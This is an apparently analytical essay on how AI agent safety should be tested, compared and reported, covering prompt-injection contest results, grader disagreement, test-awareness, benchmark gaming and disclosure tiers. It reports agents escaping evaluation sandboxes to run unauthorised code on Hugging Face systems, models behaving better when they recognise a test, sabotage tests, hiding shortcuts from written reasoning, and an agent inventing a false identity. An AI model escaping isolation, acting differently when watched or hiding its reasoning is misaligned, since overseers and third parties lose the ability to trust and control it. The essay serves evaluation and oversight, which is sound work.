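The most serious objection to splitting the duty among three parties is that each can do its part and still miss a failure that arises from the combination of model, agent and deployment, then blame the other two. Staufer and colleagues make a related point about agent builders such as HubSpot's, where the platform can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the model. A customer that is a small business is also the least able of the three to test anything. On this view, the agent developer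 should carry the whole duty, because it chooses the model and decides which settings customers get.

The objection is largely right about ordinary settings, which is why the table lists the riskiest settings the agent developer sells as the ones it must test. The developer can't test every combination, since ten optional tools allow 1,024. It can test the agent with everything switched on and block settings it isn't prepared to test. This won't always find the worst case, but it would catch the Breeze agent with web access and no review.

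HubSpot can't know which outside systems a customer will connect, so only the customer can test the agent with them connected. HubSpot could still supply a ready-made set of attacks to run before the agent goes live, which would be much less work for a small business than designing its own.

Tests before deployment may also understate how often an agent misbehaves, whoever runs them. In simulations, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. Deployers therefore also need to monitor agents in use.

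### Agents used only inside the developer's company

All of this assumes a product with customers. Developers also run agents internally, for research, coding and testing, and a rule that takes effect on release doesn't cover this internal use.

Agents used inside a company can be more dangerous than released ones, since the company may run a newer model or remove safeguards to see what the model can do. Feng, Xiong and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and ran unauthorised code on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported failures of network isolation during such evaluations. Product tests would not have protected Hugging Face, which was neither a customer nor a user.

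A standard could cover internal agents by tying the duty to access instead of release. It would apply once an agent can run code and reach a network, or use the company's passwords and internal systems. Developers can test the isolation before they run any AI, by having an engineer try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, so the duty wouldn't require them to test an agent before they are allowed to run it. This check wouldn't find every weakness a capable agent might exploit, so the developer would also need to monitor the agent while it runs. The engineer should repeat the check if someone later opens a network connection or gives the agent new passwords.

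## When results from different developers can be compared

Two safety results are comparable if a difference between them reflects a difference between the agents rather than between the tests. Suppose one company reports that attackers hijacked its agent in 2% of attempts, and another reports 10%. The second company's agent may be easier to hijack, or the company may have hired better attackers, switched off more safeguards or counted partial successes as hijackings.

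Readers can sometimes correct for differences in test conditions if developers report those conditions. For example, they can often convert between results based on different numbers of attempts, but they can't calculate an agent's result with filters from its result without them. A standard would therefore have to fix some conditions, such as which safeguards are on, and could let developers choose others as long as they report them.

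### What must match or be stated

| Condition | What the developer should state | How a mismatch misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Task version | The exact tasks, with a version number or date | Scores change when testers fix or replace tasks, even if the agent stays the same |
| Tools | The tools, accounts and network access the agent had | An agent that can't send email can't leak data by email |
| Elicitation | The scaffold, instructions, time and computing budget | A poor setup makes a dangerous agent look incapable |
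| Attempts | Tries per task, and whether attackers could learn from failures | More tries produce more successes |
| Safeguards | Which filters, confirmations and monitors were on | A bare model looks worse than a protected product |
| Grading | Who or what graded, and what counted as a failure | A lenient grader makes an agent look safer |
| Sampling error | The number of tasks and runs, and the margin of error | A chance difference looks real |

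Governments have begun to write guidance on this, mostly for simpler tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests of language models. It is the first guidance from the network, a group of government AI institutes whose members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, testers should record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, and check the detailed results for errors. But the guidance excludes evaluations of agents and tests by human attackers. The AI Security Institute reports that the network's members were still raising open questions about how to evaluate agents when they met in Seoul in July 2026.

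CAISI has published draft guidance on choosing and running automated benchmarks and reporting the results. The draft describes these benchmarks as best suited to structured tasks that are stable over time and have answers a tester can verify, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. They are less suited to changing situations or work that involves people, which make up much of what agents do.

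### Converting between numbers of attempts

Attack success rates can't be compared directly when they allow the attacker different numbers of attempts. Suppose developer A reports that prompt injection succeeds in 1% of attempts against its agent, while developer B reports that attackers who had 100 attempts succeeded at least once 50% of the time. A's agent looks much safer, but A's figure is the success rate for a single attempt, while B's is the chance of at least one success in 100.

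They can be compared if we assume that every attempt on an agent has the same chance of success, p, regardless of the outcomes of other attempts. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For B this equals 0.5 when k is 100, so 1 − p is the hundredth root of 0.5, or about 0.9931, and p is about 0.69%. B's agent is the more resistant of the two.

| Attempts | Chance of hijacking A's agent | Chance of hijacking B's agent |
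|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.69% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |

The conversion fails if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose B tested 100 scenarios with 100 attempts at each, and attackers succeeded at least once in 50 of them. If they succeeded exactly once in each of those 50, B's rate per attempt is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. If they succeeded on every attempt in those 50, it is 50%. Both cases fit B's published figure. A's figure is just as ambiguous, since a rate of 1% per attempt could mean that attackers with 100 tries would succeed in anywhere from 1% of scenarios to all of them.

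Scenarios usually differ in difficulty. If that is the only reason the attempts are not independent, B's true rate per attempt must be higher than 0.69%, so the formula makes B look better than it should. Developers could avoid the problem by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each scenario, which would let readers calculate either figure.

### What counts as an attempt

A large public competition illustrates how much results depend on these choices. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week contest on the platform of Gray Swan, an AI security company. The UK's AI Security Institute and several developers helped design the scenarios, and CAISI contributed to the analysis. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models across 41 simulated scenarios. The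 models worked as coding agents, used tools such as email, or operated a computer through its screen.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that attackers hijacked every model at least once. They succeeded 8,648 times, at rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models are now old, so the methods matter more than the scores.

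Participants could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives an overall success rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions instead would give 12.8%. Two developers could therefore report attack success rates that differ fourfold only because they used different denominators.

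Results also depend on how a successful attack is defined. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, roughly twice its published rate. A company worried about stolen data would probably want the higher figure, because the data is stolen even if the user finds out afterwards.

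The results also show that attempts in a real test are far from independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios that counted. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and every scenario received equal effort, participants should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios (80%), but they did so in only 13. The model's weaknesses were concentrated in certain scenarios, so a customer would need to know which ones.

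### Which attacks the testers use

Even when every agent faces the same set of attacks, the results depend on where the attacks came from. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model by a wide margin in the live contest, but Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier did worse in the replay. Attacks succeeded against them 53% and 51% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

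Attacks developed against strong models generally worked on weak ones, but attacks developed against weak models rarely worked on strong ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. A tester who developed attacks on a weak model could therefore report that a strong model resisted all of them, even though a determined attacker might still succeed.

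Replays also favour models that weren't in the contest, because none of the attacks were developed against them. Only 16% of the replayed attacks succeeded against one such model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It may well be more resistant than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the set included attacks tailored to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The same bias arose in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. In one test, simulated users tried over several messages to make the model break its operator's instructions. Both Claude models did better than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had expected them to do well, because human testers had developed the messages against OpenAI's own models. The Claude models may have had other weaknesses that nobody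 had looked for.

Live attackers who can adapt to each agent avoid this bias but introduce another, because they may not try equally hard against every agent. The contest's organisers hid the models' names and found that most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each. They found no clear link between how many attackers a model had and how often attacks on it succeeded, but a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results. A developer that reports on its own contest should therefore state how many people took part, what they could win and how much they knew. Gray Swan's participants could read the conversation they were attacking, which a real attacker usually can't.

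### Access, tools and settings

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, OpenAI wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because it knew its own models better and used Claude through the same public interface as any customer. Both companies also relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models, so the results don't describe the products their customers used.

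Anthropic's tests had the opposite problem and may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Most of them used text-based scaffolds that didn't follow OpenAI's recommended practice, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results. On most measures o3 still behaved better than Claude Opus 4, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the Claude models to help with misuse. Any handicap would have worked against o3, so its good result is more convincing than the other OpenAI models' bad ones.

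The exchange was useful mainly because each company tried tests that the other hadn't designed. It is weak as a ranking, and OpenAI concluded that more standardised scaffolding would make future rounds easier.

Government institutes have tried to find out which settings matter most. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agent tests by institutes and government offices from nine members of the international network. The United States belongs to the network but isn't listed as a participant, although the testers used CAISI's version of one benchmark.

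For the cybersecurity part, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, Cybench (40) and Intercode (79). In the basic setup, each model had ten attempts per puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

Most changes, such as rewording the instructions or removing a single tool, had no significant effect. Cartagena and Teixeira found that a few added sentences greatly changed how often GPT-5.2 made forbidden calls, but they measured obedience to a rule, whereas the hacking puzzles measured ability. The tools in the hacking test overlapped, so a model that lost one could often do the same work with another.

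The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, since both models did much worse on Cybench than on Intercode. If two developers reported "success on hacking tasks" from different benchmarks, a reader could tell almost nothing about which agent was more capable.

In the tests summarised in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, doubling the token limit barely helped, even though one model had reached the limit on 81% of the Cybench attempts it failed. The summary warns that stronger models might make better use of extra tokens. A limit that was high enough for an older agent could therefore understate what a stronger one can do. The summary recommends first finding the point at which extra tokens stop helping a comparable model, then setting the limit above it.

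Temperature, another setting, controls how random a model's output is. Raising it hurt one model's performance and left the other's largely unchanged. The full report and UK AISI's summary differ on which model it hurt, which shows why readers need the underlying data as well as a summary.

Both models also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The models could have worked around these faults. Still, a developer whose environment has more faults than a rival's might report that its agent is less capable, and therefore less dangerous.

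### Who grades, and what counts as a failure

Testers often use another AI model as the grader because agents produce more text than people can read. In one of its tests of Anthropic's models, OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model, disguised in about 20 ways. An automated grader gave the Claude models slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read through many of the recorded errors and concluded that the grader's mistakes accounted for most of the gap. The grader tended to miss refusals that politely redirected the user, and the Claude models refused this way more often, so a difference in style lowered their safety scores.

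Anthropic relied heavily on Claude models to summarise and score its own tests, which could have biased the results in either direction. Companies could check for this by having each other's models grade a shared sample, with people reading the cases where the graders disagree.

Grading an agent is harder, because the grader has to follow a series of actions. In the other part of the governments' joint exercise, two models acting as agents faced 156 tasks involving fraud or the leakage of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. Two other models and human annotators graded the results. On average, one model grader disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. The model graders were usually more lenient. In some cases an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied,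 but some model graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

Human graders disagreed with one another as well. One question Seah and colleagues mention is whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Developers who answer it differently will publish different scores for the same behaviour, so a standard would need to settle common cases like this in advance.

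The larger agent passed 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and the smaller one passed 23%. These pass rates mix safety with competence, because an agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing harmless work or, in some tasks, by failing to operate the tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures.

Competence can also make an agent look less safe. When Anthropic tested whether models could secretly sabotage a task, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, mainly because they were better agents in general. OpenAI's o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage for its general ability. A developer should publish results on ordinary tasks of similar difficulty next to its safety results, so that readers can tell whether an agent that did no harm was unwilling or just unable to do it.

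### Small samples and perfect scores

An agent can pass every trial in a test and still have a meaningful failure rate. If it fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An agent that passes 100 trials without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate near 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

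Those trials also need to cover a variety of tasks. Running ten tasks 300 times each gives 3,000 trials but shows little about how an agent would do on an eleventh task. In the joint hacking tests, uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts at each puzzle and then levelled off. Repeats still matter because results can differ between attempts. The two models solved 49% and 57% of the Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not on others, so a developer that counts any success in ten attempts will report a much higher ability than one that averages them.

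With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If two developers each tested an agent on a separate set of that size, a gap of less than about 11 points between their pass rates could easily be due to chance. The gap would be easier to interpret if both agents attempted the same tasks, since an unusually hard set would lower both pass rates.

A narrow margin of error can be misleading. Dziemian and colleagues put the success rate of attacks on tool-using agents at between 4.68% and 4.96%. But their participants often reused similar attacks, and four of the five groups of near-identical attacks that worked widely each came from a single person. Another contest with different participants could easily produce a rate outside that range.

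The AI Security Institute has released a tool called optstop that continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. Developers who use a tool like this should publish the stopping rule. Otherwise readers can't rule out that the tester stopped as soon as the result looked good.

### Agents that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. The AI Security Institute, which examined whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research, calls this a key issue for evaluations of model behaviour. It particularly affects comparisons between models, because some may recognise tests more often than others.

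Suppose two agents each misbehave in 10% of real situations, but one never recognises a test, while the other recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. On the same test, the first agent would fail 10% of the time and the second 2%, although they are equally dangerous to a customer. Using the same tools, number of attempts and graders for both would not remove this difference.

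An agent that thinks it is being tested can also look less safe than it would be in real use. In the governments' joint exercise, some agents carried out a harmful task while remarking that it was only a simulation. One invented a false identity for an official application and advised using such simulations responsibly. It might have refused had it believed the application was real. Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases of apparent awareness in English for one agent and five for the other, but these counts may miss cases because an agent can notice a test without mentioning it.

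More realistic tests would help. Simulated tools in the joint exercise didn't always work like the real ones, which caused errors and may have revealed to the agents that they were in a simulation. Developers can also compare test results with behavior in real use, as Anthropic does when it monitors Claude inside the company. If an agent misbehaves much more often in real use than in tests, its test scores deserve little weight.

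Testers sometimes try to measure recognition by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Whether this works depends on how the developer trained the model. If the developer penalises a model for mentioning forbidden shortcuts in its reasoning, for example, the model may learn to stop mentioning them and still take them. A tester who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would then record an improvement that hadn't happened.

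The same could happen with remarks about being tested. If one developer has penalised such remarks in training and another hasn't, the first developer's model will appear to recognise fewer tests. Developers who publish measures based on written reasoning should state whether any training rewarded or penalised the content of that reasoning. Outsiders may struggle to check this, since the companies with the most advanced models usually don't show users the raw reasoning.

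### Whether developers would game a common test

Once every developer has to publish a score on the same test, each has a reason to train for it. Even without cheating, staff may fix the failures the test reveals and neglect others, or the tasks may end up in the training data. Scores then rise more than safety does, and the test becomes less informative as people rely on it more.

Fixed security tests are especially unreliable because real attackers change their methods. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which attackers who adapted to a defence easily got past systems for which no successful attacks had been reported. CAISI also argues that security evaluations have to keep changing. This is a strong case against a fixed public list of attacks, but a weaker one against common testing in general, because testers can hide or replace the tasks.

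NIST is trying the first approach with Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform it launched in July to test models on data that their developers can't see (NIST, 2026). Outside groups supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. All the models are tested on the same data and scored the same way. In the platform's road map, NIST (2026) promises to publish results that name each model and include measures of uncertainty.

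AITE can't yet help anyone choose a safe agent. Its first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and it launched with results from only one model. NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks, but a test of agents would also need simulated websites, accounts and tools. Hidden tests also have drawbacks, because outsiders can't inspect them for faults like those in the hacking puzzles, and a developer that submits many versions of a model can learn from the scores which changes help.

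Gray Swan's contest takes the second approach, with new scenarios and models planned for each round. Scores are hard to compare across rounds because a rise from 2% in one to 3% in the next may reflect better attackers. Organisers could include a few older models in every round as a fixed point of comparison. They also have to decide who gets the attacks. Each participating developer received the attacks that worked on its own models, which helps it fix the weaknesses but makes those attacks a poor test of its next model.

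Others would standardise the conditions and let each organisation choose its tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft NIST framework, the TEVV-Athlon, that helps organisations build evaluations around their own aims instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". This makes gaming harder because there is no single test to train for. It also suits agents, which do such different jobs that a bank and a hospital, for example, have good reason to test for different failures.

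Comparing results from different developers requires some common tasks as well as standard conditions. A developer that chooses its own test can choose an easy one. Even if it states every condition in full, its score may not be comparable with a rival's, as the gap between Cybench and Intercode suggests.

A workable standard would probably combine a shared hidden test with developers' own tests. An outside evaluator would give agents that do similar work the same small hidden test, regularly replacing its tasks and retesting a few older agents each time. Developers would run their own, more specialised tests under standard conditions. Customers could use the hidden test to compare agents and the specialised tests to look for problems in the work they want done. If an agent did much better on its developer's tests than on the hidden one, customers would have reason to ask how the developer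 had chosen its tasks.

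## What a common safety report would contain, and who would see it

Readers can learn little from a safety score unless they know which version of an agent was tested, what that version could do and what the developer has changed since. Developers that publish these facts tend to scatter them across system cards, help pages and contracts. A common report would gather them under the same headings for every agent, so readers could see at once what a developer had left out.

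### What the report would state

The report would begin with the agent's product name, the exact model version, the versions of the scaffold and its instructions, and the date. A product name alone is too vague. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser warns buyers that certificates covering "the agent" without listing its tools, model versions and data flows probably don't cover the product as the buyer uses it.

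The report should then describe what the agent can do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It separates an agent's action space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy. A report needs to cover both, because an agent with little autonomy can still do great damage if it can delete a database. The report should also identify actions that nobody can undo. Listing what the agent can't do helps too. For example, Workday, a business software company, tells users that its HR agents can summarise candidates' profiles but can't make hiring decisions.

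The report would then list which actions need a person's approval, who can turn off that requirement, and how a user can stop the agent partway through. Because users can stop paying attention to approval requests, IMDA suggests monitoring how often they override the agent and how long they take to respond. If users approve nearly every request within a second, the approval step probably protects nobody.

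For logs, readers need to know which events the system records, how long it keeps them, and who can read or alter them. Opinions differ on whether to rely on the model's written reasoning. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures agents, argues against it because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. AIUC prefers records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, approvals and consequences, according to the *Response to Consultation* it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

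IMDA describes a trial with Google in which Singaporean agencies had an agent fill in applications for social assistance. The agent often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include all the information it had. This reasoning helped the testers look for a fix, but a record of what the agent typed is better evidence of the failure itself.

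For each test, the report would give the result, its margin of error, and the test conditions readers need to compare it with other results. It should also state what result would have worried the developer, because otherwise the developer could call any result reassuring afterwards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability.

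The report should describe known failures in terms that users can act on. "The agent sometimes obeys text hidden in emails" is more useful than "some robustness limitations remain". It would also list each incident from real use in one line, with the details in separate incident reports.

The entry on outside testing would name the testers and state what access they had, how long they worked, who paid them and whether the developer could block publication. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to report any notable disagreement about what the results meant, and how much time they allowed for interpreting results before release. The timing matters because outside tests that finish just before a launch can't have had much influence on it.

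Finally, the report would list changes since the previous edition and the tests the developer repeated after each change. The list should include changes outside the agent. For example, AIUC recommends a reassessment when an agent starts serving a different group of customers or when a new kind of attack appears.

### What existing templates demand

System cards, STREAM and Singapore's framework already cover parts of this list. So do AIUC-1, the standard that AIUC certifies agents against, and ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.

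| Template | Who uses it | What it covers best | Main gap for a report on an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developers releasing a model or product | Whatever the developer chooses | No fixed contents |
| STREAM | Developers reporting chemical and biological benchmarks | Test conditions, grading and uncertainty | Permissions, approvals and logs |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations deploying agents | Permissions, approvals, identity and monitoring | No public report |
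| AIUC-1 | Companies selling agents | Security controls and regular outside tests | Publication is optional |
| ISO 42001 | Organisations managing AI | Internal management | The agent's behaviour |

McCaslin and colleagues complain that system cards can be long and still omit basic details of method. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, for example, it changed a published biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, which made the test harder and more realistic. Outsiders can interpret the score only if OpenAI documents the change well.

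STREAM sets the most demanding standard for reporting test results. Developers who follow its checklist, which McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, report the number of questions, the exact model version, which safeguards were on, the number of runs and how closely graders agreed. They also compare the results with human performance or explain why they haven't. But the checklist covers only the reporting, so a developer could do well on it by fully describing a useless test. McCaslin and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to extend to fields such as cybersecurity. Extending it to agents would take more work, because developers would also have to describe the websites, accounts and tools used in each test.

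Singapore's framework comes closest to covering how an agent operates. IMDA advises deployers to require suppliers to disclose what their agents can do and how they handle data. It also advises them to tell users what the agent may do, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it malfunctions. But the guidance doesn't set a format for these disclosures, so two companies could both follow it and produce disclosures that can't be compared.

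AIUC-1 requires outside experts to test agents at least every three months, including for unauthorised tool calls. However, its requirements for transparency documents and for letting users pause or stop the agent are optional. Another requirement aims to keep useful information from attackers, and its suggested measures include limiting public disclosure of system configurations and performance metrics. A company could therefore hold the certificate, have recent test results on file and publish almost nothing from the list above.

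Certificates also depend on what the company submits. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. AIUC cautions that certificates and system cards don't prove that a particular customer has configured an agent safely. ISO 42001 certifies the management system around the agent rather than the agent itself.

A common report could take its test entries from STREAM, its entries on permissions and approvals from Singapore's framework, and its schedule for outside tests from AIUC-1.

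### A specimen report

Porter 3.2 is an invented browser agent. A short report on it might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Porter 3.2, 1 November 2026; model M-7.1, scaffold build 418, instructions version 12 |
| Action space | Opens any website, fills in forms, and uses saved passwords on sites the user selects. Can't run programs or read files on the user's computer |
| Approval and stopping | Asks before it pays, submits a form or sends a message. Business customers can switch this off for forms and messages, but not for payments. A stop button ends the task |
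| Logs | Pages, clicks, typed text and approvals, kept for 90 days. Customers can read them but not alter them |
| Prompt-injection test | 300 scenarios with 10 attempts each, by staff who could adapt their attacks. Filters on, approvals off. Any completed harmful action counted as a success |
| Prompt-injection result | At least one success in 24 scenarios (8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 12%); 60 successes in 3,000 attempts (2%) |
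| Other results | Asked for approval before paying in all 400 trials. Completed 410 of 500 ordinary tasks (82%) |
| Known failures | Webmail accounted for 50 of the 300 injection scenarios and 15 of the 24 in which attackers succeeded. Porter sometimes enters personal details that a form doesn't need |
| Outside testing | A security firm, which the developer paid, repeated 60 injection scenarios over two weeks and succeeded in 7 |
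| Changes since 3.1 | New model; can now use saved passwords. The developer repeated every test except that of the stop button |

An office manager reading this report could sensibly block Porter from webmail, because attackers succeeded in 30% of the webmail scenarios but only 3.6% of the others. The manager would also have good reason to keep approvals on for forms and messages, because attackers succeeded when approvals were off. Before letting staff use saved passwords, the manager could ask the developer to test the stop button on the new version.

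Porter made no unapproved payments in 400 trials, but its true failure rate could still be about 0.75%. A company that makes 10,000 payments a month through Porter couldn't rule out 75 unapproved ones.

The manager also can't use the report to estimate how often attackers will hijack Porter in practice. The 2% is a share of attacks, not of tasks, and the manager doesn't know how often Porter will encounter a hostile page. The manager couldn't conclude that Porter is safer than a rival whose developer reports 4%, unless the two faced comparable attacks. A hospital that wants Porter to update patient records would need its own test, because nobody has tried Porter on the hospital's system.

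Website owners would learn even less, because the specimen does not show whether Porter identifies itself as an agent. This is a good reason to add a heading for conduct on the web, a field Staufer and colleagues already include.

### Who would see which parts

AIUC recommends giving boards, auditors, supervisors and technical staff different levels of detail, all drawn from the same evidence. The most developed scheme for deciding who sees what comes from biology, where a careless report could help someone make a weapon.

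The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information into three tiers. The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the main findings, results on public benchmarks and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, would also see fully specified threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and how the testers enhanced the model's abilities. The private tier covers specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets. Only those who need this information to make decisions, such as the developer, the deployer or national security officials, would see it.

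The Forum's precautionary rule is to share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't increase the danger. An item's tier can also depend on the test results. For example, developers would normally name the model they tested, but not if the test found an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. They could share such a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

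These tiers apply directly to agents that do biological work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining agents with biological tools may create capabilities that testers wouldn't see by examining either alone. A report on a laboratory agent should therefore treat results for the combination as cautiously as results for the model.

The tiers fit a product like Porter less well. The Forum reserves details of scaffolding for trusted networks, although many of the experts it consulted wanted them public. Biological tests use scaffolding to find out how much a model can do, but a commercial agent's scaffolding is part of the product, and customers can't interpret a test without knowing which tools and permissions the agent had.

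The number of people who can use the information also differs. The public can do little with the details of a biological threat, but every Porter customer can respond to the webmail weakness by blocking webmail. The Forum's private tier lets developers warn deployers, but a private warning about a product with millions of users is practically public.

A deadline for disclosure also matters more with agents, because developers can reduce prompt injection but have not eliminated it. A rule that kept a weakness secret until the developer fixed it could keep it secret indefinitely. Working attacks need to stay secret longer than descriptions of a weakness. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks that worked on the most resistant model often worked on the others too, so one developer's fix wouldn't make them safe to publish.

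The Frontier Model Forum has since issued briefs on agent security and on sharing information about risks, but its *Publications* list, which runs to July 2026, includes no reporting tiers for agents. A version for agents might look like this.

| Reader | What they would see | Why they need it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Every heading of the report, with summary results and known failures | To decide whether to use or deal with the agent |
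| Business customers | Full test conditions, advice on settings, and early notice of changes | To configure the agent and plan their own tests |
| Other developers | Working attacks, through a confidential channel | To check and protect their own agents |
| Auditors | Raw results, test logs and the agent's full instructions | To check that the public report is accurate |
| Government | Details of dangerous capabilities and of weaknesses that threaten national security | To prepare defences or intervene |

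### The case for secrecy

Developers who want to publish less can argue that details help attackers and reveal trade secrets, and that the numbers mislead readers. On this view, the public should get a brief summary and trusted experts should get the rest.

The claim about attackers holds for working attacks but is much weaker for general results. Anyone can try to attack an agent that is on sale, and the Gray Swan contestants succeeded without knowing which models they faced. Publishing Porter's webmail weakness would still point attackers towards webmail, and some customers would be slow to respond. The developer could limit this risk by blocking webmail by default before publishing.

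Trade secrecy is a reasonable concern for the text of an agent's instructions or for a private test that was expensive to build, but it is a poor reason to hide an agent's permissions, which users can usually see when they grant them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give details that are too dangerous to publish to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The same method could protect commercial secrets. The Forum suggests publishing a rough account of how testers enhanced a model, such as the hours they spent, even if the techniques stay private.

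The worry about misleading numbers is more persuasive. Some readers would take Porter's 8% to mean that attackers hijack 8% of tasks, and a rival with an easier test could publish 1% and win customers from the more careful developer. But this is an argument for publishing the test conditions with the score, since withholding them makes the problem worse. McCaslin and colleagues describe reports that give results only for models with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

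They also cite companies in other industries that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases are a reason for someone outside an AI company to see the underlying data, though they don't show that AI developers are misleading the public.

Even if all three concerns were sound, it wouldn't follow that a trusted network is enough. Existing members or the developer would probably decide who belongs to it, and they are unlikely to include the customers and website owners who would bear the losses.

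How much to publish may also depend on what the developer claims. According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model *can't* do something dangerous. Outsiders need the evidence to check such a claim, and publishing it is less risky if the claim is true. By the same logic, a developer that advertises its agent as resistant to prompt injection should publish its methods in full, while one that has just found a severe flaw has more reason to withhold details.

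If developers publish details only when the results are good, customers and attackers will both take a missing section as a sign of trouble. A standard could avoid this by requiring every developer to publish a minimum set of details whatever the results, with exceptions only for the details of an attack.

### Telling people and websites that an agent is acting

A published report doesn't help a hotel clerk who receives an email and can't tell that an agent wrote it. IMDA advises organisations to tell users at the point of interaction, and not just in separate documentation, that they are dealing with an agent. AIUC-1 requires similar notices, and its suggested measures include having the agent disclose that it is an AI when a user asks. Both mainly cover users, though, and the clerk isn't using the agent. A common standard should require disclosure to anyone the agent contacts.

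A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a line of text in each request. Any program can copy that text, which is how some agents pass as ordinary Chrome. A signed request is much harder to fake. The agent's developer creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. The agent's software signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds the private key, and nobody altered the signed parts on the way.

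A signature gives the website owner someone to complain to and a way to block one company's agents without blocking everyone's. It doesn't reveal what the user asked for, and a hijacked agent would sign its requests too, so a signature doesn't show that the agent is behaving well. Developers also have a reason not to sign, because users may switch to agents that pose as people if shops block the ones that identify themselves. Voluntary signing may therefore not spread far without a rule that covers every developer.

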